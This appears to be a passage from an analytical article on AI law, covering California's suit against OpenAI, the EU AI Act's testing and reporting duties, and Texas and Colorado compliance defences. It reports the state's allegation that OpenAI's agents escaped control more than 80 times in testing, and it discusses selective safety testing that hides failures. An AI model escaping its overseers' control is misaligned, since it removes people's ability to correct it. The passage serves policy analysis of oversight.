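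SB 53 may still be part of the case, although the caption cites only California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state can use it to pursue a breach of another statute. SB 53 also preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so OpenAI cannot defend itself against a deception claim simply by showing that it followed its framework.

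Under the general laws, the state does not have to show that the risk was catastrophic in SB 53's sense. A public nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so it could succeed even if every statement OpenAI made was true. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but a court may count one statement made to many people as many violations. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

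OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. If other labs have the same problem, there may be reason to regulate all of them, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's statements were accurate. The later reports are better evidence of openness, although they don't change what the public had been told before the attack.

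The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The California Attorney General says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state wants the details because the number of incidents doesn't show how serious they were. Without a full list, neither the state nor the public can tell whether OpenAI has described typical incidents or only the least embarrassing ones.

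No court has ruled on these allegations. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private groups can bring such disputes to court under the unfair competition law if they can show standing.

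### The EU's outside standard

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Developers must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act describes good testing only in general terms, so the EU published a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025.

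The code's safety and security chapter covers several of the choices that make selective testing possible. Companies that sign it agree to test rigorously enough for others to reproduce the results, and to put at least as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would. With some exceptions, they must also involve independent outside evaluators. Before releasing a model, they send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

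Random samples are harder to manipulate than examples the company picks, but five are unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If a model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of requests, five samples have about a 90 per cent chance of containing none (0.98 to the power of 5). Small samples are more useful for spotting a badly designed test, such as one that cuts the model off before it finishes its answer. The public sees less than the AI Office, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

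A company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but according to the code, this is not conclusive evidence. Harmonised standards give stronger protection. These are European standards written at the Commission's request and listed by the Commission in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that meets one has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

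ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption by itself. European standards bodies have adopted it, but adoption is a separate step from publishing a reference to it in the *Official Journal*. Its content also doesn't match the Act, because it was written for organisations worldwide to manage risks according to their own objectives, while the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights and places specific duties on particular systems. European standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI systems. A company that advertises its 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act claims more than the certificate can show, though much of the paperwork may be useful for both the certificate and the Act.

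The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before that date comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, follow a separate timetable, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it.

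The Commission can fine a company for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request. If the Commission asked for every run of a weapons test and the company sent only the one the model passed, the company would have broken the law even if the model was safe. This is a more direct remedy for selective testing than SB 53 provides, but it depends on what the Commission asks for. If it requested "the results of your final evaluation", the company might answer completely and truthfully while leaving out both failed runs.

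### Legal credit for following NIST

Some US states give companies a legal advantage for following NIST's voluntary framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify. The original version of Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar defence that named both documents, but the company also had to fix the violation.

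There is a good case for such defences, because they give small companies a reason to adopt sensible practices before anything goes wrong and spare states from writing detailed technical rules. But it is hard to tell whether a company has "substantially" complied with a framework that sets no pass marks and doesn't require every outcome. A court could ask for the record of unmeasured risks that the framework calls for, and a company that had never kept one would have a much weaker defence.

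The Texas defence also works against selective testing, because a company that relies on its internal review must have found the violation itself. A company that ran only easy tests and found nothing wrong could not use this defence if somebody else discovered the problem.
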